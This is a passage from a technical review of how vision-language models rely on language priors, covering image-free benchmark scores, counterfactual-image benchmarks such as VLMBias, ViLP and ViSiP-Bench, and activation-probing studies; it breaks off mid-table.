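Asadi and colleagues also trained a question-only model. They removed the images from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with about three billion parameters, on 100,000 of its questions. On the private test questions, the model scored higher than every frontier VLM in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

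Leaked test questions probably don't explain the result, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA and the final test set was private. General medical knowledge probably doesn't explain a lead over radiologists either. The model most likely learned patterns in how the questions and options were written, as earlier question-only models did when they beat human guessers.

The result is therefore strong evidence about ReXVQA. If a model trained on ReXVQA scores high on it, we learn little about whether that model can read an X-ray. The result is weak evidence about the frontier models, because it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro uses the same regularities.

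### What filtering by mirage removes

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure for making existing benchmarks fairer. It tests every model in a comparison without images, removes every question that any of them answered correctly, and then tests the models with images on the remaining questions. They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Benchmark | Questions removed (%) | Three random guessers would remove (%) | GPT-5.1, before → after | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
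|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 75.3 | 57.8 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74.3 | 48.8 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 77.0 | 48.8 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Luck matters even more here than in the ratios, because one lucky guess by any model removes a question. With four options, three models guessing independently at random all miss a question with probability $0.75^3$, or 42%, so they remove 58% of questions on average.

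A rough calculation gives a better idea of how many MMMU-Pro questions the models can really answer from the text. Suppose that all three know the answers to the same share $k$ of the questions and guess the rest at random. Their average image-free accuracy is 47.4%, so

$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}=0.474,\qquad k\approx 0.30$$

B-Clean would then remove 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.58, or about 70% of the questions, close to the actual 75%. So B-Clean could remove three quarters of a benchmark even if only about three tenths of it were answerable from the text. This calculation is only an illustration, because the real models surely know partly different things.

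Repeated trials would reduce the role of luck. MMMU-Pro's rule requires more than five correct answers out of ten, which a random guesser achieves on only about 2% of four-option questions. A model that always picks the same option would still pass by luck unless the tester also shuffles the options.

The scores after filtering are in some ways more informative than the number of questions removed. A VLM that ignored the image would score zero on the remaining questions if it repeated its image-free answers, since those were all wrong, and around chance if it guessed afresh. The three models score between 67% and 73% on MMMU-Pro, which is very good evidence that they use the images there.

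On MicroVQA the models score between 15% and 23%, close to chance. The filter also selects hard questions, so these scores don't show that the models can't read microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 802 removed questions correctly without images. With images, it got about 604 right, including at least 148 of the 346 it had missed without them. That is at least 43%, compared with 15% on the 240 questions that remained. GPT-5.1 couldn't answer the 346 or the 240 from the text, but another model could answer the 346, and such questions seem to be easier with the image too. Some of the 240 may also have wrong or debatable answer keys.

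Asadi and colleagues point out that the model ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. The changes are small. On the filtered MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions out of 428. They caution that filtered scores are relative and meaningful only for the models used in the filtering.

### Free-form questions in four wordings

In a multiple-choice test, a model without the image can use clues from both the question and the answer options, so its score doesn't show how much it inferred from the question alone. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used free-form answers instead, and a language model compared them with the correct ones. Random guessing scores almost nothing in this format.

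The dataset contains 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, each with its original question. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions per image. One is a harder version of the original question, two build on smaller questions about details of the image, and the last, called Vision-Grounded, is based on the image alone. The Vision-Grounded question shares no text with the original and was the hardest for all eleven VLMs.

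Singla and colleagues ran the image-free test on six open models, leaving out commercial ones because of the cost. The table shows accuracy in percent for the original questions and the hardest wording.

| Model | Original, with image | Original, no image | Hardest, with image | Hardest, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 3.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 6.7 | 15.9 | 3.7 |
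| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7 | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8 | 5.4 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

Image-free accuracy ranges from about 1% to 9% across all the wordings, and from 2.2% to 3.9% on the hardest one. This is far below the 44% to 50% that frontier models reach on MMMU-Pro. The models are smaller and the questions are different, but the answer format probably explains much of the gap. Text-only models do very well on several of the source benchmarks, including ScienceQA and AI2D, when they can choose from a list.

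The design was meant to show how much models depend on the wording. If textual clues explained why accuracy drops from the original questions to the hardest ones, accuracy without the image should drop by a similar amount. It drops by only 2 to 5 points, compared with 25 to 40 with the image, so the new questions must be harder mainly for other reasons. Reviewers also corrected 42.8% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the hardest questions, compared with 12% to 22% for the other wordings.

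Singla and colleagues describe a wide gap on the hardest questions between open models, which scored 10% to 16%, and commercial models, which scored 27% to 38%. Their range for open models leaves out Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 42.0%, the highest of the eleven models.

Low image-free accuracy also doesn't prove that the language prior has no influence when the image is present, because image-free accuracy only measures how often the prior matches the correct answer. A strong prior can still be wrong. For example, a model that always answers "two" when asked how many people are in a picture will usually be wrong about crowds, with or without the image.

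Singla and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points on held-out questions of the kind it had trained on. On 200 questions from other sources, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, depending on the wording used in training. They take these gains as a sign that the model relies less on text. Better reasoning or learning the expected format could equally explain the better answers with the image, as they concede for the first set of questions.

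### Removing part of the evidence

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tests seven open VLMs with several methods of weakening the visual evidence without removing the image entirely. Most of its experiments use 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark in which models must say whether a certain object is in the picture.

In the first experiment, discarding a random three quarters of the image vectors that the language model receives lowered the POPE scores of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about three points. This is weaker evidence that the models make little use of the image than it seems, because the vision encoder has already mixed information from different parts of the image. The remaining quarter of the vectors may still represent most of the picture.

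Blacking out part of the image itself avoids this problem. With the top half black, accuracy on POPE fell from 94–98% to 85–89%. With three quarters black, it was still 76–81%. Chance is 50%, but many objects remain visible, so these scores are compatible with normal use of the image.

In Lan and colleagues' "no image" condition, the models received a completely black picture, since some of them can't run without an image. Accuracy on POPE fell to 50% or 51% for six models and 57% for Gemma 3. On A-OKVQA's four-option multiple-choice questions, which require general knowledge, the models still got 38% to 51% right. Chance is 25%, although Lan and colleagues describe all the models as near chance in this condition. The models' accuracy above chance was 25% to 40% of its normal level, in the same range as Gemini 3 Pro's on the benchmarks above.

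A black image differs from a missing one because "no" is a correct answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" when the image is black. This may explain why, in a version of the test with "unknown" as an extra option, Qwen3-VL-32B never chose it for the black image but chose it 81% of the time when noise replaced three quarters of the image signal. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B never chose "unknown" in either case, though it would have been a reasonable answer for the noisy image.

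The most specific experiments target the object in the question. Lan and colleagues took POPE questions whose right answer is "yes" and either blacked out the object along its exact outline, blacked out a box around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table shows the percentage of these questions to which each model still answered "yes".

| Model | Original | Outline black | Box black | Object replaced |
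|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

A black shape with the outline of a baseball glove still looks like a baseball glove. Even when a black box covers a baseball player's hand, "yes" is a sensible guess because the glove could be behind it. The last column is the fairest test because the object is visibly gone, and the models still answered "yes" for between a quarter and two thirds of its 117 images.

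With a black picture, the models showed little preference for "yes" over "no", so these wrong answers don't come from the question alone. Something in the rest of the scene, such as the player and the field, must lead the models to answer as if a glove were there. This is closer to the shortcuts in VQA-CE, which combine words with objects, than to a language prior in the sense of $P(A\mid Q)$.

Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly a model prefers "yes", using the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

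$$\Delta=\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})$$

Each alteration reduced this margin, often without changing the answer. As with LLaVA-1.5 on paired photographs, a change in the image can affect a model that still gives the usual answer.

### World knowledge, textual clues or leaked questions?

A correct answer without the image can have three sources, and they matter for different reasons. World knowledge is a real ability, although not a visual one. Textual clues are a defect of the benchmark. If the model has seen the test questions, its score may not carry over to new questions at all, with or without images. Changing the questions should help to tell these sources apart:

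| Source of the answer | Change that should lower image-free accuracy |
|---|---|
| World knowledge | Refer to something only the picture identifies, such as "the highlighted area" instead of "Nebraska" |
| Textual clues | Rewrite the answer options, or ask for free-form answers |
| Leaked questions | Use new questions of the same kind, written after the model's training |

The text-only model's performance on ReXVQA is the best evidence for textual clues, because leaked questions can almost be ruled out there. World knowledge clearly plays a part in MMMU-Pro and the medical benchmarks. In an example from Yue and colleagues, a question asks for the order of the stages of a bacteriophage infection shown in a figure. Llama 3 replied that it couldn't see an image but still gave the correct order, which is textbook biology. Medical questions often include a case history, from which a good doctor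 would also draw some conclusions before looking at the scan.

The evidence for leaked questions is more circumstantial. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which Asadi and colleagues attribute to patterns learned from the published data. But a name like MicroVQA also tells the model that the question is about microscopy. (The prompts in their main experiment named the benchmarks too, so this effect is part of the scores.)

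Leaked answers can't explain much for the six open models that Singla and colleagues tested. The original questions came from public benchmarks, so a model that had memorized the answers should have been able to give them without the image, but none got more than 8.7% right. The models could have refused some questions whose answers they had memorized, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

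The distinction between knowledge and leaks is also unclear, because a model may have been trained on the source of a question without seeing the benchmark. MMMU's questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, and VQA-RAD is based on a free online database of medical cases. No published result separates knowledge from leaks for the frontier models on MMMU-Pro. The obvious way to separate them would be to run the same models without images on newly written questions in the same subjects and format.

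### Models since mid-2026

Later studies have mostly measured mirage rates instead of image-free accuracy. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) found rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 VLMs on about 19,000 examples from ten domains. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) reports rates between 45% and 88% for ten models before they were trained to decline. It counts answers based on blank or mismatched images, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those from *Mirage*. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the image to label likely mirages, then looks for traces of them inside the model. The behavior is evidently common well beyond the four frontier models in the March study.

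The newest frontier models score even higher on MMMU-Pro with images. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. It also describes the benchmark as eliminating shortcuts and guessing, which is hard to reconcile with models from 2025 answering almost half of the questions correctly without images. None of the image-free studies discussed here included these newer models, so their scores without images are unknown.

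## Pretrained models shown images that contradict expectation

Counterfactual images directly test whether a model follows its prior when the picture contradicts it, which accuracy measured without images can't show. Researchers alter or generate a picture, such as one of a chicken with three legs, so that the right answer differs from the usual one, then ask an ordinary question about it.

Showing a model an image that contradicts expectation is a more precise test than removing the image, because the model still receives an image and a question, and the language prior predicts a particular wrong answer. Asked how many legs a three-legged chicken has, a model can answer correctly, give the answer people would expect without looking ("2"), or make some other mistake ("7"), and researchers can count each kind of answer separately. They can also check whether different models give the same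 wrong answer to the same question, which studies of older VQA models rarely did.

### The images in VLMBias

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2025) introduced VLMBias, a set of altered images from seven domains. For the animal pictures, o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals, and Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. Human reviewers kept only the pictures that clearly showed three or five legs, which left 23 birds and 68 mammals. Image generators also made the logos, while computer programs drew the flags, boards, illusions and grids.

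Each picture comes with two neutral wordings of the question that don't mention the expected number, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal."

Vo and colleagues tested five VLMs from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In the version published at ICLR (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), they divide the answers into the three kinds. The table gives average percentages for the five models.

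| Domain | Alteration | Correct | Expected wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 | 94.14 | 3.74 |
| Car and shoe logos | Different number of points, circles, stripes or curves | 6.13 | 92.99 | 0.88 |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25 | 88.92 | 1.83 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 | 5.83 |
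| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26 | 93.45 | 4.29 |
| Optical illusions | Lines or circles changed so that the textbook answer is wrong | 50.87 | 49.05 | 0.08 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 | 34.11 |
| Average | | 17.05 | 75.70 | 7.25 |

Accuracy was 1.01% for birds and 2.50% for mammals. It was 0.44% for car logos, which are often tiny in the picture, and 17.57% for shoe logos. On Sudoku and Go boards, no model gave a correct answer.

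All five models scored 100% on 66 unaltered images. This shows that they recognize the subjects and know the usual numbers, but it doesn't show that they can count, because a model could get a perfect score by identifying the animal and recalling how many legs it usually has.

The dataset has 1,392 images but only 398 different altered pictures, because each picture appears in three sizes and half of the illusions are unaltered originals.

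The illusions also raise the average score, because their questions have yes/no answers. Without them, average accuracy is 11.4%. The models scored 50.87% on the illusions, which Vo and colleagues describe as close to chance, but most weren't guessing at random. GPT-4.1 was right on 92.17% of the original illusions and 5.05% of the altered ones, so it gave the textbook answer almost every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, scoring 42.68% on the originals and 65.91% on the altered ones.

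In the patterned grids, the number of circles or tally marks in a cell follows a pattern across the grid, except in one cell. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so the expected answer comes from the neighboring cells rather than from something the model learned in training.

### The same wrong answers across model families

The 75.70% in the table is a share of all answers. Dividing it by the share of wrong answers gives the fraction of errors that match the expectation. The last column leaves out the illusions because their questions are yes/no and have only one possible wrong answer.

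| Model | Correct | Expected wrong answer | Share of errors that match | Same, without illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02 | 76.79 | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.59 | 76.63 | 91.9 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88 | 76.62 | 89.0 | 87.9 |
| o3 | 18.50 | 74.81 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
| o4-mini | 20.25 | 73.66 | 92.4 | 91.6 |

About nine in ten errors match the expected answer for every model, although the models come from three developers.

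The five models must often have made the same mistake on the same question. On the leg questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the expected wrong answer every time and o3 did so 93.77% of the time, so models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the same wrong number on about 94% of them. Even if o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 never departed from the expected wrong answer on the same question, all five models gave it on at least 71% of the leg questions. That minimum is 65% for logos, 67% for game boards and 45% for flags.

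This is much more direct evidence of a shared prior than similar drops in accuracy would be. It doesn't show that the models learned the prior from the same data, because almost any large collection of text or photographs would teach a model that dogs have four legs.

The errors are also stable. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on each question, the most frequent answer made up 92.79% of the answers on average. At least one of the five answers was right for only 26.55% of questions.

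### Changing the background, the prompt and the reasoning

Vo and colleagues repeated the counting questions with several changes to the image or prompt. The table again shows averages for the five models.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.05 |
| Subject's name printed above the picture | 12.56 |
| Instruction to ignore prior knowledge and use only the image | 18.92 |
| Request to double-check the answer | 19.75 |
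| Background removed | 38.14 |

Printing a name such as "Adidas" above the picture lowered accuracy for every model, with the largest drops for o4-mini (6.6 points) and o3 (6.4 points). Telling the models to look carefully or check their work helped only slightly.

Removing the background more than doubled accuracy and cut the expected wrong answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. For animals, this meant cropping the picture to the legs, so the model no longer saw a complete dog or chicken. But other wrong answers rose from 7.25% to 26.74%, so accuracy rose by 21 points while expected answers fell by roughly 41. The familiar context clearly encourages the expected answer, but the models often miscount without it too.

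Vo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed two models an example of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animal task rose from 9.52% to 25.27%, while o4-mini's rose only from 0.18% to 1.84%. They then described the examples as verified and added a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy reached 60.81%, though it may sometimes have copied "5" from the example. o4-mini gave the usual number in only 13.04% of its answers, down from 97.25%, but it was right just 8.30% of the time.

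For o3, o4-mini and Grok-4, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell. The expected wrong answer became steadily rarer as the reasoning got longer, so the late drop in accuracy must come from other mistakes. These are correlations, because the models set their own reasoning length and probably reasoned longer about some domains than others. o3 wrote no reasoning for 36.1% of the questions.

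Access to cropping and zooming tools raised o4-mini's accuracy on the largest images only from 23.18% to 25.08%. The model used the tools on fewer than a third of the questions.

### ViLP

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLP, a benchmark of 300 questions, each paired with three images. One image fits the usual answer and the other two contradict it. For instance, a question about the tall animal with the longest neck suggests a giraffe, but the image may show an elephant or a camel. Image generators made the pictures, and people selected and refined them. Models answer in one word, and a list of synonyms and plurals helps with marking.

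In the main version, a statement that points to the usual answer comes before the question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Usual image, with statement | Contradicting images, with statement | Contradicting images, no statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.67 | 98.33 | 98.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.33 | 70.00 | 59.33 |
| GPT-4o | 91.00 | 66.17 | 56.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.33 | 60.50 | 48.00 |
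| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81.00 | 35.33 | 41.50 |
| GPT-4o without images | 92.33 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

GPT-4o almost never gives the unusual answers without the image, so nearly all of its 66.17% score must come from using the image. The score therefore needs no correction for chance, unlike the multiple-choice scores of models tested without images.

Luo and colleagues expected the misleading statement to make the questions harder. It did for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by ten points. They suggest that the statement clarifies what the question is about. If so, some of the errors made without the statement come from misunderstanding the question rather than from the language prior.

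Models can also score low because they don't follow the answer format. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 1.67% because it often wrote a detailed analysis instead of one word. ViLP's main results give only accuracy, not the share of errors that match the usual answer, so they are less specific evidence of a prior than VLMBias's results.

Vo and colleagues also object that some questions are ambiguous. One asks which animal stores fat in its humps and shows a horse with humps, which is arguably no longer a horse. People still scored over 98% on the contradicting images, so ambiguity can't explain most of the models' errors.

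### How VLind-Bench checks knowledge and perception first

A model can fail on a counterfactual image because it doesn't recognize the object, or because it won't agree with a strange statement in any form. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2025, test for these problems before they test for the language prior. One of their images shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. At each stage, the model must correctly judge one true and one false statement:

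1. **Knowledge.** With an ordinary picture of the statue, the model judges from common sense whether it holds a torch or a sword.
2. **Perception.** With the altered picture, it judges whether the statue is there and whether an umbrella is there.
3. **Acceptance.** With the altered picture and a sentence that says the statue holds a sword, it judges the torch and sword statements again, following the sentence.
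4. **Language prior.** It judges the same two statements from the altered picture alone.

The benchmark has 302 situations that contradict expectation, in 11 subject areas, and most of its images come from DALL-E 3. Only items that pass the first three stages count toward the final score. In the table, the acceptance score includes only items that passed the knowledge stage. The last column shows unfiltered results for the language-prior test.

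| Model | Knowledge | Perception | Acceptance | Language prior | Language prior, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 88.1 | 97.7 | 78.6 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4V | 90.1 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 77.6 | 75.6 |
| LLaVA-NEXT 72B | 94.4 | 95.7 | 76.1 | 58.6 | 46.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 59.9 | 92.1 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 58.6 | 73.5 | 28.2 | 14.6 | 21.0 |

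Without the filtering, LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B look equally weak, but with it they score 42.0 and 14.6, respectively. Many of LLaVA's failures came from missing knowledge or from rejecting the unusual fact even when it was stated in text.

LLaVA-NEXT 72B still fails on about 41% of the items for which it passes every check. In these cases, it accepts that the statue holds a sword when a sentence states this, but not when only the picture shows it. This is consistent with a language prior, but the perception check is too easy to rule out a perception failure. It tests whether the model can see the statue, but not whether it can tell a sword from a torch. A model that sees the statue but can't make out what is in its hand would pass the check and could then reasonably guess a torch.

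Scores by subject suggest that it matters whether a picture can show a property directly. GPT-4o's language-prior score was 99.2% for size but 61.0% for weight, which a picture can show only indirectly. OmniLMM scored zero for weight.

### ViSiP-Bench and the models of 2026

None of the papers on VLMBias, ViLP and VLind-Bench reports a score for a model released in 2026. The newest models they cover are GPT-5 and Grok-4, both from 2025, which Vo and colleagues tested on VLMBias. Grok-4 averaged 17.71%, no better than the older models. GPT-5 averaged 30.72%, mostly because it counted 84.72% of the altered chess positions correctly, and it scored only 4.76% on animals. GPT-5's average may contain a copying error. The results list 18.15% for both game boards and grids, but no number of correct answers out of the 168 for game boards gives that percentage.

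In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, dates from October 2026 and has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about scenes that are rare but possible. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114, and the question asks what he wrote. Most of the models they tried answered 114.

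Claude Opus 4.7 listed 1,200 common expectations and proposed three real exceptions to each. Images came from the web where possible and from image generators otherwise. Annotators then wrote four-option questions that did not hint at anything unusual.

ViSiP-Bench doesn't assume that all models have the same prior. Each model first answers without the image, and this answer counts as its prior. If $a_B$ is the answer without the image, $a_V$ the answer with it and $a^*$ the correct one, the prior adherence rate is

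$$\text{PAR}=P(a_V=a_B\mid a_B\neq a^*)$$

Questions that a model answers correctly without the image don't count. GPT-5.5 had only 39 of these out of 4,500, so its prior was nearly always wrong, as intended.

| Model | Prior adherence | Accuracy | Share of errors that match the model's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.01 | 69.94 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.64 | 68.00 | 89.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.44 | 65.87 | 89.2 |
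| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.04 | 63.01 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.28 | 54.94 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.67 | 51.29 | 87.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 72.11 | 21.45 | 91.8 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. If a model picked its wrong answers at random, a third of them would match its prior, since each question has three wrong options. The actual shares are between 81% and 92%. Some of these matches could come from a general preference for one answer letter, which would also make a model repeat its prior answer.

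The problem therefore persists in 2026 models, but these scores are far higher than those on VLMBias. The two benchmarks can't show whether the models improved, because their questions are very different and no model appears in both tables.

Ma and colleagues also compared the answers six models gave without seeing the image and found that agreement was below 80%. Priors are widely shared, but a fixed list of expected answers will be wrong for some models on some questions.

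Their results mostly contradict their conclusion that larger models don't rely on their priors less: adherence falls from 51.51% to 30.04% between the smallest and largest InternVL3.5 models, and from 63.18% to 37.03% in the Qwen2.5-VL family. In VLMBias, however, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected wrong answer more often than the 7-billion one (67.94% against 52.56%). The smaller model made more mistakes of other kinds, so it wasn't much more accurate (16.62% against 13.87%). Larger models seem better at recognizing unusual scenes, but not at counting small changes to familiar objects.

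Ma and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning only on Qwen3-VL-8B, and it made the model's results worse. Adherence rose from 42.67% to 47.71%, and accuracy fell by eight points.

### Is it a prior, or just poor perception?

VLMs often miscount even when an image contains nothing unusual. Vo and colleagues cite earlier work in which VLMs counted objects in ordinary photographs correctly only 20% to 48% of the time. Models that miss the fifth leg may therefore be unable to see it, rather than misled by a language prior.

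Poor counting should produce a variety of wrong numbers, but the wrong answers on VLMBias are mostly the expected number. That number is usually only one away from the correct one, so a model that misses an extra leg gives the same answer as a model that ignores the image. The flags and game boards are better evidence because some have an extra element and others have one missing. A model that always undercounted would sometimes give a number other than the expected one, yet 89% of the answers for flags and 93% for boards match the expected number.

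Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Average accuracy was 100% on the original images and 25.11% on the altered ones. These results add little, because the right answer was always "yes" for the originals and "no" for the altered images, so a general preference for "yes" would produce the same pattern.

Human scores show that the pictures are clear enough. In one study, 78 people each saw ten animal pictures, half of them altered, for a fixed time and then chose from several answers.

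| Viewing time | Correct on altered images | Expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.00 | 34.44 |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.00 | 17.50 |
| 1 second | 82.86 | 14.29 |
| 2 seconds | 93.75 | 5.00 |

People also give the usual number when they see an image only briefly. The comparison with the models' 2.12% isn't exact, because the models had to produce a number themselves. The study covers only animals, so it doesn't show how well people count the lines on an altered Go board.

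Moondream-2B, a model with two billion parameters that can point to objects, counts legs by listing the coordinates of each one it finds. It was right for 74.36% of the altered animals, so the extra legs are visible to a small model, although this doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 or o3 can see them. Tripling the image size raised the five models' average accuracy by less than three points, so image size isn't the main obstacle.

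The most useful controls keep the model and the picture the same and change something else. Two Molmo models, which can also point, scored 29.49% on average when the question began with "How many" and 45.29% when it told them to count. They pointed much more often with the second wording. Poor perception can't explain the difference, because the models' visual ability was the same in both cases. Printing the subject's name above the picture, which also leaves the object unchanged, lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on average.

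Ma and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-VL-8B on sentences about rare but real exceptions to its strongest expectations, and its accuracy on ViSiP-Bench rose from 51.29% to 59.01%. Training on text evidently affects how the model answers questions about pictures. The gain may not carry over to other kinds of question, because Claude Opus 4.7 proposed exceptions for both the training sentences and the benchmark.

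A simple classifier given only the output of LLaVA-OneVision's vision encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy, while the full model did no better than chance.

These controls show that expectations cause some of the errors, but poor perception could still cause many others. GPT-4o passed nearly 90% of VLind-Bench's final test, where the altered object is often conspicuous, while GPT-4.1 got every altered game board wrong. A prior most likely overrides the visual evidence when that evidence is weak, as in the earlier example with an unreliable cue. To estimate how much each factor contributes, researchers would need to test the same models on unfamiliar objects that are equally hard to count, such as invented animals with three or five legs.

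## What happens inside the model when picture and prior disagree

When a VLM receives a picture of a blue banana and answers "yellow", either the color never reached the language model in a usable form, or it did and the prior outweighed it. The answer is the same in both cases, so most researchers who try to tell them apart examine the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every part of the input. This requires access to the model's weights, so the studies below cover open models with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, not the largest commercial ones.

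They rely on four methods:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some fact, such as the banana's color, from an activation $h$. It computes $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$ and learns $w$ and $b$ from labeled examples. If it works on new pictures, the fact is there in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.
- Early decoding applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. This gives scores for "blue" and "yellow" at each layer, as if the model had to answer at that point.
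- Swapping, usually called activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. If the answer changes, those activations influence it.
- Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations, usually the average difference between two conditions: $h'=h+\alpha d$.

### Is the color there when the answer is wrong?

Several of these studies use Visual CounterFact, a dataset from *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025). It contains photographs of everyday objects recolored to look wrong, such as a blue strawberry, and pictures that reverse the usual relative sizes of two objects.

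In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on 493 of the color pictures. For each object, they measured the distance between a model's activations for the altered picture and for the ordinary one, at a layer before the pictured color typically overtakes the usual one. If poor perception caused the wrong answers, this distance should be smaller when the model answers with the usual color.

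The table shows five of the models. The ratio is the average distance for answers with the pictured color divided by the average distance for answers with the usual color.

| Model | Pictured color wins | Usual color wins | Ratio of distances | Answers flipped by a full swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 460 | 33 | 1.20 | 78 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 356 | 137 | 1.02 | 82 |
| InternVL2 8B | 281 | 212 | 0.96 | 63 |
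| InternVL2 26B | 411 | 82 | 0.99 | 72 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 454 | 39 | 0.96 | 84 |

The ratio was between 0.81 and 1.20 for all ten models, and distances were not consistently smaller in failures. Across 3,451 individual answers, the distance predicted the outcome barely better than chance.

Linear probes gave a similar result. They could decode the altered attribute fairly well a tenth of the way through each model and almost perfectly by the middle. Their confidence was nearly the same whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

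This is good evidence that the color information survives in most of the failures on this dataset, but it doesn't fully justify Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that the models "already see". The distance reflects any difference between the two pictures, not just color, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes could have learned features that merely accompany the color. A probe is also trained on labeled examples to extract the color from the activations, and the model's own later layers may not extract it as well.

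They also found that the final gap between the scores for the two colors predicts how often a model succeeds, with a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models. This is close to true by definition, because a model succeeds when the pictured color has the higher final score.

The swapping experiment copied activations from the run with the ordinary picture into the run with the altered one. Copying them at every position changed 60% to 84% of answers from the pictured color to the usual one. In most models, copying only the image positions worked almost as well, while copying only the text positions changed at most 2%.

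The image positions therefore carry the color at that stage. But after the swap, the model has information about a yellow banana, and "yellow" is the right answer for that picture. The experiment doesn't show why a model answers "yellow" when the blue banana's activations are intact. As expected, none of the 900 swaps changed an answer from the usual color to the pictured one, since the ordinary picture and the prior both favor the usual color.

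### Does the image win by default?

Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three models two questions with each picture, one about the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") and one about general knowledge ("What color are most strawberries?"). The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Ordinary picture, "most" | Altered picture, "most" | Altered picture, "this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next 7B | 84.17 | 37.91 | 81.74 |
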